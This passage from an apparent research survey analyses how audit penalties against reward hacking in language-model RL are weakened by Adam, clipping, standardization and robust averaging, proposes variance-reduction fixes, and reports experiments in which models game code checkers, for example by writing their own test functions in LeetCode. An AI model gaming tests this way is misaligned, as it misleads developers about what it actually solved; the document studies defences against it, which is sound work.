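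Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, simulated the same after-effect by inserting one gradient of 10 into a random series that averaged 0.1. The average gradient recovered in about 50 steps, but the average squared gradient stayed elevated for more than 200. They also found gradient spikes of up to 1,000 times the typical size while pretraining language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Setting those gradients to zero improved the smallest model.

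Their optimizer therefore resets both averages at regular intervals and limits gradient spikes in individual parameters to a multiple of $\sqrt v$, keeping their sign. With their example multiple of 50, a penalty 40 times the ordinary size would pass unchanged, but the penalty for an audit probability of 0.1% would not. The benefit of deleting spikes in pretraining doesn't justify deleting audit penalties, because each penalty also accounts for hacks that escaped auditing.

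When norm clipping comes before Adam, as it usually does, the after-effect nearly disappears, because a gradient clipped to twice the ordinary length barely raises $v$. But clipping also limits the penalty's effect to that of about two ordinary steps.

### When catches recur

Adam's slowdown also shrinks the steps that reinforce uncaught hacks, which partly offsets the weakened penalty. The size of this offset depends on how long $v$ stays high compared with the time between catches.

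At a hack rate of about 0.4%, a batch in the running example contains about one hack, and audits catch one about every hundred batches. The combined advantage of the hacks is roughly +1 in the 99 batches without a catch and −199 in the batch with one. If one parameter had exactly these gradients, with evenly spaced catches and no norm clipping, Adam would move it as follows over each hundred steps.

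| $\beta_2$ | Movement toward hacking | Movement away from hacking | Net, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | +5.0 | −9.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.99 | +5.2 | −8.4 | −3.2 |
| 0.95 | +10.2 | −5.8 | +4.4 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ hardly changes between catches, so Adam divides rewards and penalties by nearly the same number, and the penalty keeps almost its full weight relative to the rewards. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ is high when the penalty arrives but falls by more than 99% before the next one. Adam therefore divides the penalty by a large number and most of the rewards by much smaller ones, so the parameter moves toward hacking even though the average gradient is −1.

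This matters in practice because language-model developers often choose the smaller value. Heilman and Mohanty list 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.999 for the older BERT. Li and colleagues used 0.99 for LeetCode and 0.999 for Countdown-Code.

At the running example's hack rate of 5%, audits catch a hack about once every eight batches, and the policy moves away from hacking on net at all three settings. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, deterrence would therefore stop working once hacks became rare.

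Noise from other answers reduces the bias because $v$ then falls less between catches. If ordinary gradients fluctuated by about 10 around their average of +1, the net movement at 0.95 would drop from +4.4 to roughly +0.5. Kingma and Ba consider smaller steps desirable when gradients are noisy, because the direction is less certain. For scaled penalties, smaller steps have the same benefit as a lower learning rate, as long as $v$ changes slowly enough to shrink rewards and penalties alike.

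Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that Adam can fail in this way. They had it minimize a function of one variable, limited to the range −1 to 1, whose slope was a large number $C$ at every third step and −1 otherwise. The average slope is positive, so the best point is −1. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, Adam converged to +1, the worst point, because it divided the large slope by almost $C$. They constructed similar failures for every pair of settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including a version in which the large slope appears at random, as the penalty for a caught hack does.

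Those examples could require very large slopes when $\beta_2$ was close to 1. Heilman and Mohanty showed that Adam can fail at any setting even when all slopes have sizes between 1 and 3. Their large slope is only slightly above 2, so it barely outweighs the two steps of −1 that follow. A penalty of twice the break-even value leaves a much wider margin, and their theorem doesn't imply that Adam fails with that penalty. They also cite work showing that Adam converges if the developer chooses $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to suit the problem.

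AMSGrad, Reddi and colleagues' remedy, divides by the square root of the highest value $v$ has reached so far. In the example with a catch every hundred steps, this changes the net movement at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ from +4.4 to −2.2. But this maximum never falls, so after one catch the model learns more slowly from ordinary answers for the rest of the run.

A $\beta_2$ close to 1 also has the drawback that $v$, the average squared gradient, changes slowly. When gradients grow after a period of small ones, $v$ is too small for a while, and the steps are too long. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces persistent loss spikes to periods when $v$ no longer reflects the current gradients.

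Short runs behave differently because Adam corrects for starting its running averages at zero. The Countdown-Code runs had 40 training steps with two optimizer updates each. At the eightieth and last update, $\hat v$ is close to a plain average over the whole run, and a first isolated spike would move a parameter by about 0.9 learning rates, instead of 3.2 in a long run. Li and colleagues state that their analysis of single updates does not identify the optimizer's contribution to their results.

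### The critic's share of the update

A caught hack has a squared error of almost 40,000, which dominates the training of PPO's critic. If the critic predicts about zero for every answer and a quarter of the batch's 256 answers are accepted, the squared errors of the other answers add up to about 64, so the one caught hack accounts for 99.8% of the total.

The critic's gradient can also shrink the policy's update if the program clips both networks' gradients by their combined length. Suppose that after a catch the policy's gradient has a length of 20 and the critic's has a length of 100. Their combined length is about 102, so clipping it to 1 leaves the policy with an update of length 0.2. The batch with the penalty would then change the policy less than half as much as an ordinary batch, whose update has a length of 0.5.

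Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, encountered this problem with rewards of ordinary size. They trained agents to defend a simulated computer network and added a constant to every reward. This didn't change which policy was best, but it moved the critic's targets away from zero. Their standard PPO implementation clipped the gradients of the policy and critic together under one limit, so the critic's large errors also shrank the policy's updates, and learning became highly ineffective.

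Across the constants Bates and colleagues tried, the critic's gradient was 4.3 to 14.4 times as long as the policy's. A shared clipping limit of 1 therefore restricts the policy's update to a length of at most 0.23 at the lowest ratio and 0.07 at the highest. They then gave the two networks separate parameters and separate limits, and in the simplest setting all 25 runs found the best policy for every constant. They tuned other training settings at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to separate clipping alone.

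Separate clipping limits for the policy and critic would keep the critic's error from shrinking the policy's gradient, but the policy's own gradient, with length 20, would still exceed its limit. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the shared-limit problem.

### Replacing clipping with a robust average

Garg and colleagues also tested how PPO's clipping rules affect the heavy-tailed gradients described earlier. They started with a version that didn't clip the probability ratio, the critic's loss or the gradient, then added the rules back while measuring the gradients during repeated updates on the same batch. The rules removed much of the heavy tail that these updates produced.

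If handling outliers is the main benefit of clipping, a statistical method designed for outliers should be able to replace it. Garg and colleagues divided each batch into blocks, averaged the gradient within each block and combined the block averages $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_b$ by their geometric median,

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{j=1}^{b} \lVert \mu - \hat\mu_j \rVert .$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. An extreme block pulls on it no harder than any other block, however far away it lies. On seven of eight simulated robot tasks, this method clearly improved on PPO without clipping and came close to standard PPO, which uses all three rules, though it did not beat it. The result supports the view that the rules mainly offset heavy tails.

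The same robustness is harmful for a scaled penalty. Suppose the program divides the running example's 256 answers into eight blocks of 32, and an audit catches one hack. With a baseline of zero, the hacks' advantages average about −6 per answer in the block with the catch and +0.05 in the other seven. The mean of the blocks is −0.7, but the median is about +0.05, almost the same as without an audit. The penalty would move the median substantially only if at least half of the blocks contained a catch, which would require the developer to audit about 43% of answers.

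The method guarantees that its estimate is probably close to the true mean, but at this sample size the guarantee is too loose to help. The error bound is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. For the scaled penalty, that ratio is 4.47 / 16, or 0.28 per answer, while the true average penalty is only 0.1. An estimate of zero is well within that distance of the true average, but it would remove the deterrent.

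The scaled penalty is zero for 1,999 answers out of 2,000 and 200 for the remaining one, so its average comes entirely from that one answer. Any estimator that limits the influence of one answer in 2,000 therefore also limits the penalty, whether it uses a median, a clipped gradient or a rule that skips unusual batches. In a symmetric distribution, by contrast, an estimator can discount extreme values on both sides without changing the average.

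## Ways to reduce the noise and keep the penalty

The scaled penalty is rare and large, so every limit in the training pipeline weakens it. A developer can make the penalty smaller and more frequent, or add it after the step that would shrink it. Five of the seven methods below can keep the expected gradient correct, but capping the weights and relying on a learned penalty model bias it.

### Predict the verdict and correct the prediction

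Suppose the developer has a hack detector, such as a second language model, that gives each accepted answer a probability $q$ of being a hack. Training can charge every answer for this predicted probability and use audits only to correct the prediction. The penalty is then

$$L\left[q + \frac{Z}{p}(H - q)\right],$$

where, as before, $Z$ marks an audited answer, $H$ marks a hack and $L$ is the full-audit penalty. Since $Z/p$ averages 1, the two $q$ terms cancel and the average penalty is $LH$, the same as under a full audit. This holds even for a poor detector, as long as it makes its prediction before the audit draw.

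In the running example, a hack with $q = 0.9$ loses 1.8 points if it isn't audited, so its reward is −0.8. If an audit catches it, its reward is −20.8 instead of −199. The average is still −1, but training now discourages this hack in every batch.

Only $Z$ is random once the policy has written the answer, and $Z/p$ has variance $(1-p)/p$. The variance due to the audit lottery is therefore

$$L^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(H-q)^2\big]\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

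Without a detector, $q$ is zero and the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(H-q)^2]$ equals the hack rate of 0.05, which gives the earlier figure of 19.8. A detector with a mean squared error of 0.01 reduces that figure to 3.96. Estimating the average penalty to within 10% then takes about 41,500 answers instead of 200,000.

Detectors with the same mean squared error can leave very different outliers. A detector that gives four in five hacks a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0 has an error of 0.01. A hack it misses still receives −199 when an audit catches it, but this happens only about once in 39 batches. A detector that gives every hack a probability of 0.55 has nearly the same error, but a caught hack receives about −90, and this happens once in eight batches.

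False alarms can cancel the gain. If a detector gives a probability of 1 to every hack and also to 5.3% of honest answers, its mean squared error is again 0.05. Only half of the answers it flags are hacks, so lowering $q$ to 0.5 for every flagged answer, an adjustment called calibration, would halve the error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates a language-model judge by fitting two parameters on a small labeled set.

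The limits in the pipeline now affect only the corrections. If the code clips rewards at −10, the hack with $q = 0.9$ still has an expected reward of −0.89, but a hack with $q = 0$ has an expected reward of +0.89, the same as without a detector. Clipping therefore does little harm to deterrence unless the detector misses the hack.

The formula adds $(1 - Z/p)\,q$, a term that averages zero and cancels part of the noise, so statisticians call $q$ a control variate. They call the whole estimator doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that predictions alone are biased by the model and weighting alone has high variance, and that the combination uses each to offset the other's weakness.

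Because random audits have known weights, the expected penalty is correct even if the predictions are wrong. Good predictions also keep the expected penalty nearly correct when the weights are wrong. In the earlier example, audits of very long programs failed half the time, which halved the expected penalty for their hacks from 2 to 1. With $q = 0.9$, the expected penalty would fall only to 1.9.

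*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to choose between versions of a service, such as a chatbot. A language model scores every conversation, and human reviewers check some of them. The paper connects the estimator to 1994 work on missing data and to prediction-powered inference, a recent method for combining a few verified labels with many predictions. When classifying support tickets, the algorithm found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%.

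The formula still requires labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used it to estimate how well a judge picks the best of several answers, on a scale where random choice scores 0%. The estimate was 21.0% with labels for all prompts and 23.2% with labels for a tenth of them, but the 95% confidence interval widened from 4.4 to 11.8 percentage points.

Two papers use related estimators to train language models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains on people's choices between pairs of answers. It uses a preference model to predict how often people would prefer the new policy's answers, then corrects the prediction with the recorded choices. The correction's weights come from the new and old policies' probabilities instead of an audit probability. *ABC* (2026) uses learned value and advantage functions as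 control variates in training on checkable tasks. The gradient stays unbiased, and the method performed competitively with Dr. GRPO. Neither paper applies the idea to penalties from random audits.

A fivefold reduction may be too much to expect from a judge that is no stronger than the system it evaluates. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites a proof that such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed. However, some hacks may be easier to recognize than the problem is to solve. For example, a judge can notice a redefined test function without knowing how to write the correct program.

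### Correct the advantages of a whole group

A program can keep standardization from canceling the scaled penalty by standardizing first and scaling afterward. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman described such a method in the October 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, and Li and colleagues prove its properties in Proposition 8.

The developer audits all the accepted answers in a group with probability $p_g$, or none of them. The program computes standardized advantages $A_i^w$ from the cheap rewards. If it audits the group, it also computes $A_i^F$, the advantages under a full audit. Training then uses

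$$\hat A_i = A_i^w + \frac{Z_g}{p_g}\left(A_i^F - A_i^w\right),$$

where $Z_g$ is 1 if the developer audits the group and 0 otherwise. Both sets of advantages are fixed before the audit draw, so the average of $\hat A_i$ is $A_i^F$. In the earlier group of eight, with an audit probability of 1%, the method gives these advantages:

| Answer | Group not audited (99%) | Group audited (1%) | Average | Full audit |
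|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +1.62 | −347.5 | −1.87 | −1.87 |
| Real solution | +1.62 | +26.7 | +1.87 | +1.87 |
| Each failure | −0.54 | +53.5 | 0 | 0 |

The method also avoids reward clipping, because a hack's reward in the audited group is only −1. The method applies the factor of 100 after both operations.

Standardizing the advantages a second time would undo the correction. In an audited group, the corrected advantages have a standard deviation of about 141, and dividing by it would return the hack's advantage to −2.47. The hack's average advantage would again be +1.58, as with a scaled reward. Li and colleagues therefore switched off the trainer's own standardization. They could leave its centering on because the corrected advantages already add up to zero in each group.

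The variance of an answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1-p_g}{p_g}\left(A_i^F - A_i^w\right)^2,$$

so the audit lottery is still there. The caught hack's advantage is about 214 times its usual size, compared with 232 times for a scaled reward with centering. Auditing whole groups does remove the noise from the choice among similar hacks. Ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping and Adam can still shrink the penalty.

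### Estimate the penalty's gradient separately

Moya and colleagues leave the checker's reward unchanged and compute a second gradient for hacks. From one batch, they estimate $\hat g$, the gradient of the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and $\hat h$, the gradient of the probability of a hack. They weight each caught hack by $1/p$ in $\hat h$.

In both estimates, the program subtracts the average of the other answers to the same prompt as a baseline. This baseline adds no bias, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes for a similar method.

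To limit the damage to correct answers, Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction removes the part of $\hat h$ that points along $\hat g$:

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g \cdot \hat h}{\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g .$$

If $\hat g$ is accurate, a small step along $-v$ leaves the acceptance probability unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so whatever probability the hacks lose goes to correct answers.

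For a policy with two parameters, let $\hat g = (3, 0)$ and $\hat h = (2, 1)$. The gradient of the probability of a correct answer is $\hat g - \hat h = (1, -1)$. A step of $-0.01\,\hat h$ lowers the hack probability by 0.05 and the correct-answer probability by 0.01. The projection gives $v = (0, 1)$, and a step of $-0.01\,v$ raises the correct-answer probability by 0.01 but lowers the hack probability by only 0.01, a fifth as much as the first step.

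In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues apply the correction after AdamW, a variant of Adam, has computed its step $d$. The total change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = d - b\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $b$ is the length of $d$ or a small minimum, whichever is larger. None of the earlier limits can shrink the correction. The minimum lets it act even when the checker accepts every answer in the batch, in which case GRPO produces no update of its own.

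However, dividing $v$ by its length also cancels the factor $1/p$. With one audit probability for all accepted answers, $\hat h$ and $v$ are both proportional to $1/p$, so their direction doesn't depend on $p$. For the same $d$, a batch with one caught hack receives a correction of the same length as a batch with ten, and a batch without a catch receives none. The average correction therefore weakens as catches become rarer.

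This matters less when catches are frequent. In one of Moya and colleagues' settings, about 39% of answers are hacks at the start of training, and each batch has 16 answers. With an audit probability of 25%, about 81% of batches would contain a catch at first, compared with 12% in the running example.

Subtracting a fixed multiple of $\hat h$ instead would give the correct average penalty. But whenever an audit caught a hack, the full effect of a penalty of 200 would reach the parameters, and no later step would limit how much this damaged good answers. Adding the projection introduces another error. Moya and colleagues prove that sparse audits give the right average correction when $\hat g$ is exact, but in practice the program estimates both $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ from the same small batch. They warn that at small audit probabilities a single correction may fail to oppose hacking.

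### Cap the weights and accept a known bias

A developer can cap the weight $1/p$ at $M$. When $1/p$ exceeds $M$, the cap lowers the expected penalty from $L$ to $LpM$. The developer knows $p$ and $M$, so they can calculate the size of the bias.

If every answer has the same audit probability, capping the penalty is equivalent to choosing a smaller one. In the running example, a cap of 75 lowers the expected penalty from 2 to 1.5 and the variance from 20 to about 11. The standard deviation and the expected penalty both fall by a quarter, so the noise relative to the penalty stays the same. With a cap of 50, the expected penalty only offsets the gain from hacking.

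Capping the weights reduces relative noise when they differ between answers. Suppose nine tenths of hacks each have a 10% chance of being audited, and the other tenth, which look harmless, each have a 0.1% chance. The weights are then 10 and 1,000. A cap of 100 lowers the average penalty by only 9% but reduces the variance by a factor of about eleven.

This trade is dangerous for deterrence, although a statistician estimating an average would accept it. The whole bias falls on the harmless-looking hacks. Their expected penalty drops from 2 to 0.2 and their expected reward rises to +0.8, so training makes them more common. To deter every kind of hack, the developer needs $LpM$ to exceed the gain of 1 even at the lowest audit probability, which in this case requires a cap above 500.

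Biased estimators are common where weights are unstable. Xu and colleagues clip their probability ratios to avoid extreme values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes MAGIC, an estimator that blends weighted data with a model's predictions, which lowers variance but introduces some bias in finite samples.

Li, Tian and colleagues mention another option, reward winsorization, which replaces the most extreme rewards with a less extreme value from the same data. The cutoff is usually a percentile, which works badly with scaled penalties. Only one answer in 2,000 receives −199, so replacing the lowest 0.1% of rewards with the next value up would give caught hacks a reward of 0.

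Li and colleagues propose low-pass budgeted audits, which don't use the weights. Within each batch, the developer audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted answers, until the budget runs out. Each caught hack gets the unscaled reflected penalty. Hacks in the remaining groups keep their reward, so the expected update differs from that of a full audit. But chance has little effect on which groups are audited, so the update has little noise.

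The audit order matters because an uncaught hack is reinforced most when few other answers pass. With standardized advantages and groups of eight, auditing a hack that is the only passing answer reverses seven times as much reinforcement as auditing one of seven passing hacks. Li and colleagues prove that, among rules that audit whole groups by pass count and apply a fixed penalty, their order leaves the least total advantage on hacks. The proof assumes that the value of an audit does not rise with the number of passing answers.

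This method still needs a substantial number of audits. If the checker accepts a quarter of the 256 answers in the running example, auditing 1% of the accepted answers means less than one audit per batch on average. An unscaled penalty on at most one or two answers can't outweigh the rewards for about a dozen hacks.

### Audit suspicious answers more often

Since each penalty can have its own weight, a developer can spend more audits where they reduce the variance most. For a fixed expected number of audits, the lottery variance is smallest when

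$$p_i \;\propto\; \lVert s_i\rVert\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(H_i - q_i)^2\big]},$$

where $s_i$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, as long as no probability exceeds 1. This is a form of Neyman allocation, a rule for dividing a survey sample among groups that vary by different amounts. Without a detector in the penalty formula, $q_i$ is zero and the square root is that of the answer's hack probability, so the most suspicious answers get the most audits. With calibrated predictions in the formula, the square root becomes $\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$, and the most uncertain answers get the most audits.

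Suppose a simple score marks 10% of answers as suspicious, and 41% of those answers and 1% of the rest are hacks. The overall hack rate is then 5%, as in the running example. If the gradients have equal lengths, the rule sets the audit probability at 4.2% for suspicious answers and 0.65% for the others, which keeps the average at 1%.

| | Uniform audits | Suspicious answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
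| Audit probability | 1% | 4.2% | 0.65% |
| Scaled penalty for a caught hack | 200 | 48 | 308 |
| Caught hacks per batch | 0.128 | 0.436 | 0.015 |

The lottery variance falls from 19.8 to 9.3, and audits catch about three and a half times as many hacks. Using the same score to predict verdicts, and choosing audit probabilities to match, lowers the variance further to 7.6. Ao and colleagues found a similar reduction in simulated selection problems, where a rule based on Neyman's cut total costs by 48% to 50% compared with uniform audits.

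On average, a policy gains nothing by disguising a hack to lower its suspicion score, because the penalty rises in proportion as the chance of being caught falls. This holds only if the full penalty reaches the parameters, and the limits in the pipeline shrink a penalty of 308 more than one of 48. A minimum audit probability, or floor, bounds this effect by capping the penalty. In the example, a floor of 0.5% keeps every penalty at or below 400.

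Group-level corrections can use the same approach, but auditing a group takes one audit per accepted answer. Li and colleagues tested a version that gave higher audit probabilities to groups with fewer accepted answers, with a floor of 10%. Sakib and colleagues had favored groups with more accepted answers to reduce the variance on a fixed collection of coding attempts. Li and colleagues chose their probabilities using 1,000 groups in which they had checked all 5,250 accepted answers. This took more labels than the training run, which used only 1,498 audits.

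### Train a penalty model on the audit results

A developer can also train a model on the audit results and apply a penalty of $Lq$ to every answer, instead of correcting a detector's predictions. The random selection of answers for audit no longer affects the update directly. In the running example, every answer's penalty lies between 0 and 2, which is too small to trigger the pipeline's limits on outliers.

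*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) analyzes a method of this kind. The method trains a verifier to predict correctness from a limited set of labeled solutions, then fine-tunes the language model to maximize the verifier's scores. To guard against verifier errors, it optimizes the policy for the worst case over a set of candidate reward functions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses its judge's calibrated probabilities directly as training rewards.

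The expected gradient is now only as accurate as the model. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 to four out of five hacks and 0 to the fifth. The recognized hacks receive a reward of −1 and the others receive +1, so training replaces recognized hacks with unrecognized ones, even though the average reward of a hack is initially −0.6. With audit corrections added, both kinds would have an expected reward of −1.

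*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern with ordinary language-model judges. As training went on, the judge used in training gave the policies higher and higher scores, while a more reliable judge began to score them lower.

Continued random audits can reveal hacks that the model misses, so the developer can retrain it on them. These examples arrive slowly at first. If the model misses a fifth of hacks, audits in the running example find a missed one about every 39 batches. Audits catch only about five hacks of any kind in the first 40 batches, far too few to train a detector from scratch, so calibrating an existing judge is more realistic at that stage.

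### Audit more answers with a smaller penalty

Raising the audit probability keeps the expected gradient correct and lowers the variance and the size of each penalty. It needs no detector or change to the training code. The following figures are for the running example over 1,000 steps, at ten minutes per audit.

| Audit probability | Reward of a caught hack | Variance of the penalty | Batches with no catch | Expert hours |
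|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −199 | 19.99 | 88% | 427 |
| 10% | −19 | 1.99 | 28% | 4,267 |
| 20% | −9 | 0.99 | 8% | 8,533 |
| 50% | −3 | 0.39 | 0.2% | 21,333 |

At a 20% audit rate, a caught hack's reward fits within a clipping range of −10 to 10, and nearly every batch contains a caught hack, so gradient-norm clipping and Adam cause less bias. Auditing only accepted answers would cut auditing hours to about a quarter if the checker accepts a quarter of all answers.

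A developer who can't run more audits can generate fewer answers and audit a larger share of them. The average penalty is then about as precise as before, and each penalty is smaller, but the policy has fewer answers to learn from. The developer can also change the audit probability during training, provided they set it before each draw and divide the penalty by the current value. They could audit more in early batches, or when recent audits have found many hacks.

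Lowering the penalty without adding audits leaves the relative noise unchanged and reduces the margin for audit errors. If the full-audit penalty $L$ were cut from 2 to 1.2, hacking would become profitable again if audits missed more than a sixth of the hacks they examined, rather than more than half.

| Method | Expected gradient | Variance | Limits it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and correct | Correct for any prediction made before the audit | Proportional to the detector's mean squared error | All of them for hacks that the detector recognizes with near certainty |
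| Correct group advantages | Correct, even with standardized advantages | Still high, but no noise from the choice among hacks in a group | Reward clipping and standardization |
| Separate hack gradient | Correct with a fixed multiplier and no projection, biased if the correction has a set length | High with a fixed multiplier, bounded with a set length | All, if applied after the optimizer |
| Cap the weights | Biased by a known amount | Lower, but relative noise falls only if weights differ | Any limit that the capped penalty stays within |
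| Unequal audit probabilities | Correct if each weight matches its own probability | About half in the example | None fully; penalties shrink for suspicious answers and grow for others |
| Learned penalty model | Biased by the model's errors, which the policy can exploit | No direct audit lottery | All |
| More audits, smaller penalty | Correct | Lottery part proportional to $(1-p)/p$ | All, if the audit probability is high enough |

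## What training experiments found

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of penalties divided by the audit probability. When they audited 28% of accepted answers, scaled penalties almost eliminated hacking, but the models solved fewer problems than models trained with a less noisy audit rule. Moya and colleagues also divided by the audit probability, but their method then rescaled the correction to a fixed length. Neither study audited less than 10% of accepted answers in any run.

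### The two environments of Li and colleagues

The experiments used the Countdown-Code puzzles and LeetCode programming problems introduced earlier. The LeetCode environment comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026).

| | Countdown-Code | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, all parameters trained | Qwen3-4B, only a small added adapter trained |
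| Strong check | Compares the expression with the original numbers and target | Runs the problem's real tests |
| Reward for an accepted answer | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for a well-formed rejected answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a hack under a full audit | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Answers per step | 32 prompts × 8 | 16 prompts × 16 |
| Share of hacks at the start | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Usual audit budget, as a share of accepted answers | 28% | 33% |

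Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already learned to hack during training without audits. Li and colleagues applied the strong check to every answer to measure the results, but training used only the verdicts within the audit budget. They judged success mainly by late hacking, the average share of hacks among all answers in steps 31 to 40.

Each comparison was preregistered, with its methods, main measure and decision rule recorded in version control before the runs began. The main comparisons were run three times with different random seeds, but many of the smaller ones were run only once.

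### Random audits with an unscaled penalty

In LeetCode, Li and colleagues first audited a third of the accepted answers at random and gave each caught hack the unscaled reward of −2.5. Late hacking was 46% to 56% across the three seeds, about the same as the 53% in a single run without audits. Auditing whole groups at random at the same rate did only slightly better, with late hacking of 36% to 52%.

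Comparing expected rewards predicts this failure. A hack's expected reward was 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52, while an honest failure received 0.5. In Countdown-Code, a hack's expected reward under unscaled random audits was 0.64, compared with 0.2 for a failure, and hacking late in training reached 50% in the one run with random group audits. These runs standardized advantages, so expected rewards are only a rough guide to how strongly training encouraged or discouraged hacks.

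In the LeetCode runs with random single-answer audits, 91% to 93% of answers late in training contained a test function written by the model. Many of these answers also passed the real tests, so the audit counted them as correct and training continued to reward writing test functions. On problems outside the training set, models trained with random group audits tried to replace the tests about equally often on easy and hard problems. However, only 1.9% of their answers were hacks on the easiest third of problems, where the program was usually correct anyway, compared with 31.8% on the hardest third.

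The low-pass rule audits the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. With the same unscaled penalty and budget rule, it brought LeetCode hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. It also used about half as many audits, because the budget is a share of the accepted answers and shrinks as hacks disappear. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random group audits. At these budgets, choosing the audits well was enough to suppress hacking without scaling the penalty.

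### Scaled penalties in Countdown-Code

To test the scaled penalty, Li and colleagues audited each accepted answer in Countdown-Code with 28% probability and gave each caught hack a reward of −5.94. They used centered advantages, which keep the expected gradient correct. The hacking rate late in training fell below 1% in all three seeds, compared with 50% in the run with random group audits and an unscaled penalty.

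Gradient clipping and the optimizer did not stop the penalty from working, which fits the earlier analysis of frequent catches.

However, these models were less accurate than those trained with the low-pass rule. On 1,000 problems outside the training set, with eight answers each, they scored 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points lower in the three seeds (p = 0.040). In the second and third seeds, they solved about 41% and 45% of the problems, while the low-pass models solved about 52% in both. Late in training, the gap in correct answers was 4.5 to 11.1 points (p = 0.055).

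In the first seed, the model trained with unscaled random group audits scored 5.3 points below the low-pass model, even though almost half of its answers were hacks. The scaled penalty eliminated nearly all hacks in that seed, but the model trained with it did not solve more problems.

Unfinished answers explain part of the gap. With scaled penalties, 3.3% to 13.9% of the answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% under the low-pass rule. To check whether the limit caused the gap, Li and colleagues let the models continue the unfinished answers to 4,096 tokens. Only 9 of the 1,779 answers became correct, and the gap barely changed. Among finished answers, the low-pass models were still 4.5 to 5.9 points more accurate.

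Two variations, each run with a single seed, support the earlier calculation for a group with four hacks and four failures. Late hacking was 19.06% when Li and colleagues standardized the advantages, compared with 0.82% when they did not and 50% under unscaled random group audits. The three methods rank in the same order in that calculation.

The other variation reduced the scaled penalty so that a hack's expected reward was 0.2, the same as an honest failure's. A caught hack then received −2.37 instead of −5.94, and late hacking was 14.73%. Rewarding hacks less than failures also helped in LeetCode under full audits. When hacks received the same reward as failures, late hacking was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three seeds. A reward of −2.5 eliminated hacks in all three.

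### Why accuracy fell

Li and colleagues compared several audit methods in Countdown-Code to find out why unbiased corrections lost accuracy. One was the group-level correction, which applies the scaling after standardization.

| Method | Late hacking, seed 1 | Accuracy on new problems compared with the low-pass rule, in points | Audits, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass rule | 0.08% | 0 | 1,403 |
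| Full audit | 0.12% | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 | 5,089 |
| Scaled penalty | 0.82% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction, equal audit probabilities | 2.19% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, more audits where few answers pass | 0.27% | −1.2 (one seed) | 1,498 |
| Random group audits, unscaled penalty | 50.12% | −5.3 (one seed) | 2,368 |

The group-level correction with equal audit probabilities lost 8.0 to 11.5 points of accuracy, while the full audit stayed within about two points of the low-pass rule in every seed. The two methods have the same expected gradient on any given batch, so that gradient doesn't explain the loss. The main difference between them is that the group-level correction chooses its audits at random.

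In one seed, giving groups with few accepted answers a higher audit probability raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though it did not change the expected gradient.

Li and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from the randomness of the estimate and the allocation of audits, but they have not identified which part of the randomness causes it. One possibility is that a large penalty on a few hacks also suppresses the reasoning they share with good answers. Another is that uncaught hacks keep changing the policy between corrections. Longer answers alone don't explain the loss, because accuracy fell by a similar amount in all three seeds with the group-level correction, even though their average length late in training varied from 677 to 1,117 tokens.

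The evidence is less direct for the scaled penalty itself, because Li and colleagues do not report its exact counterpart, a full audit with centered advantages. They did run the low-pass rule with centered advantages, and those models solved 54.6% and 54.2% of new problems in the second and third seeds, 14.0 and 9.4 points more than models trained with the scaled penalty. Centering therefore doesn't explain the loss, and noise remains the most likely cause.

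In LeetCode, the group-level correction had late hacking rates of 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16%, and its accuracy on new problems did not differ detectably from that of the low-pass rule. But accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so a loss like the one in Countdown-Code could easily have gone undetected in these runs.

### Heavier penalties and fewer audits

According to the deterrence argument, a heavier penalty can make up for fewer audits. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this in LeetCode, where they lowered the low-pass rule's budget from 33% to 10% of accepted answers. At 10%, with the usual reward of −2.5 for a caught hack, late hacking was 40% and 45% in two seeds. At 20%, it was below 0.3% in both.

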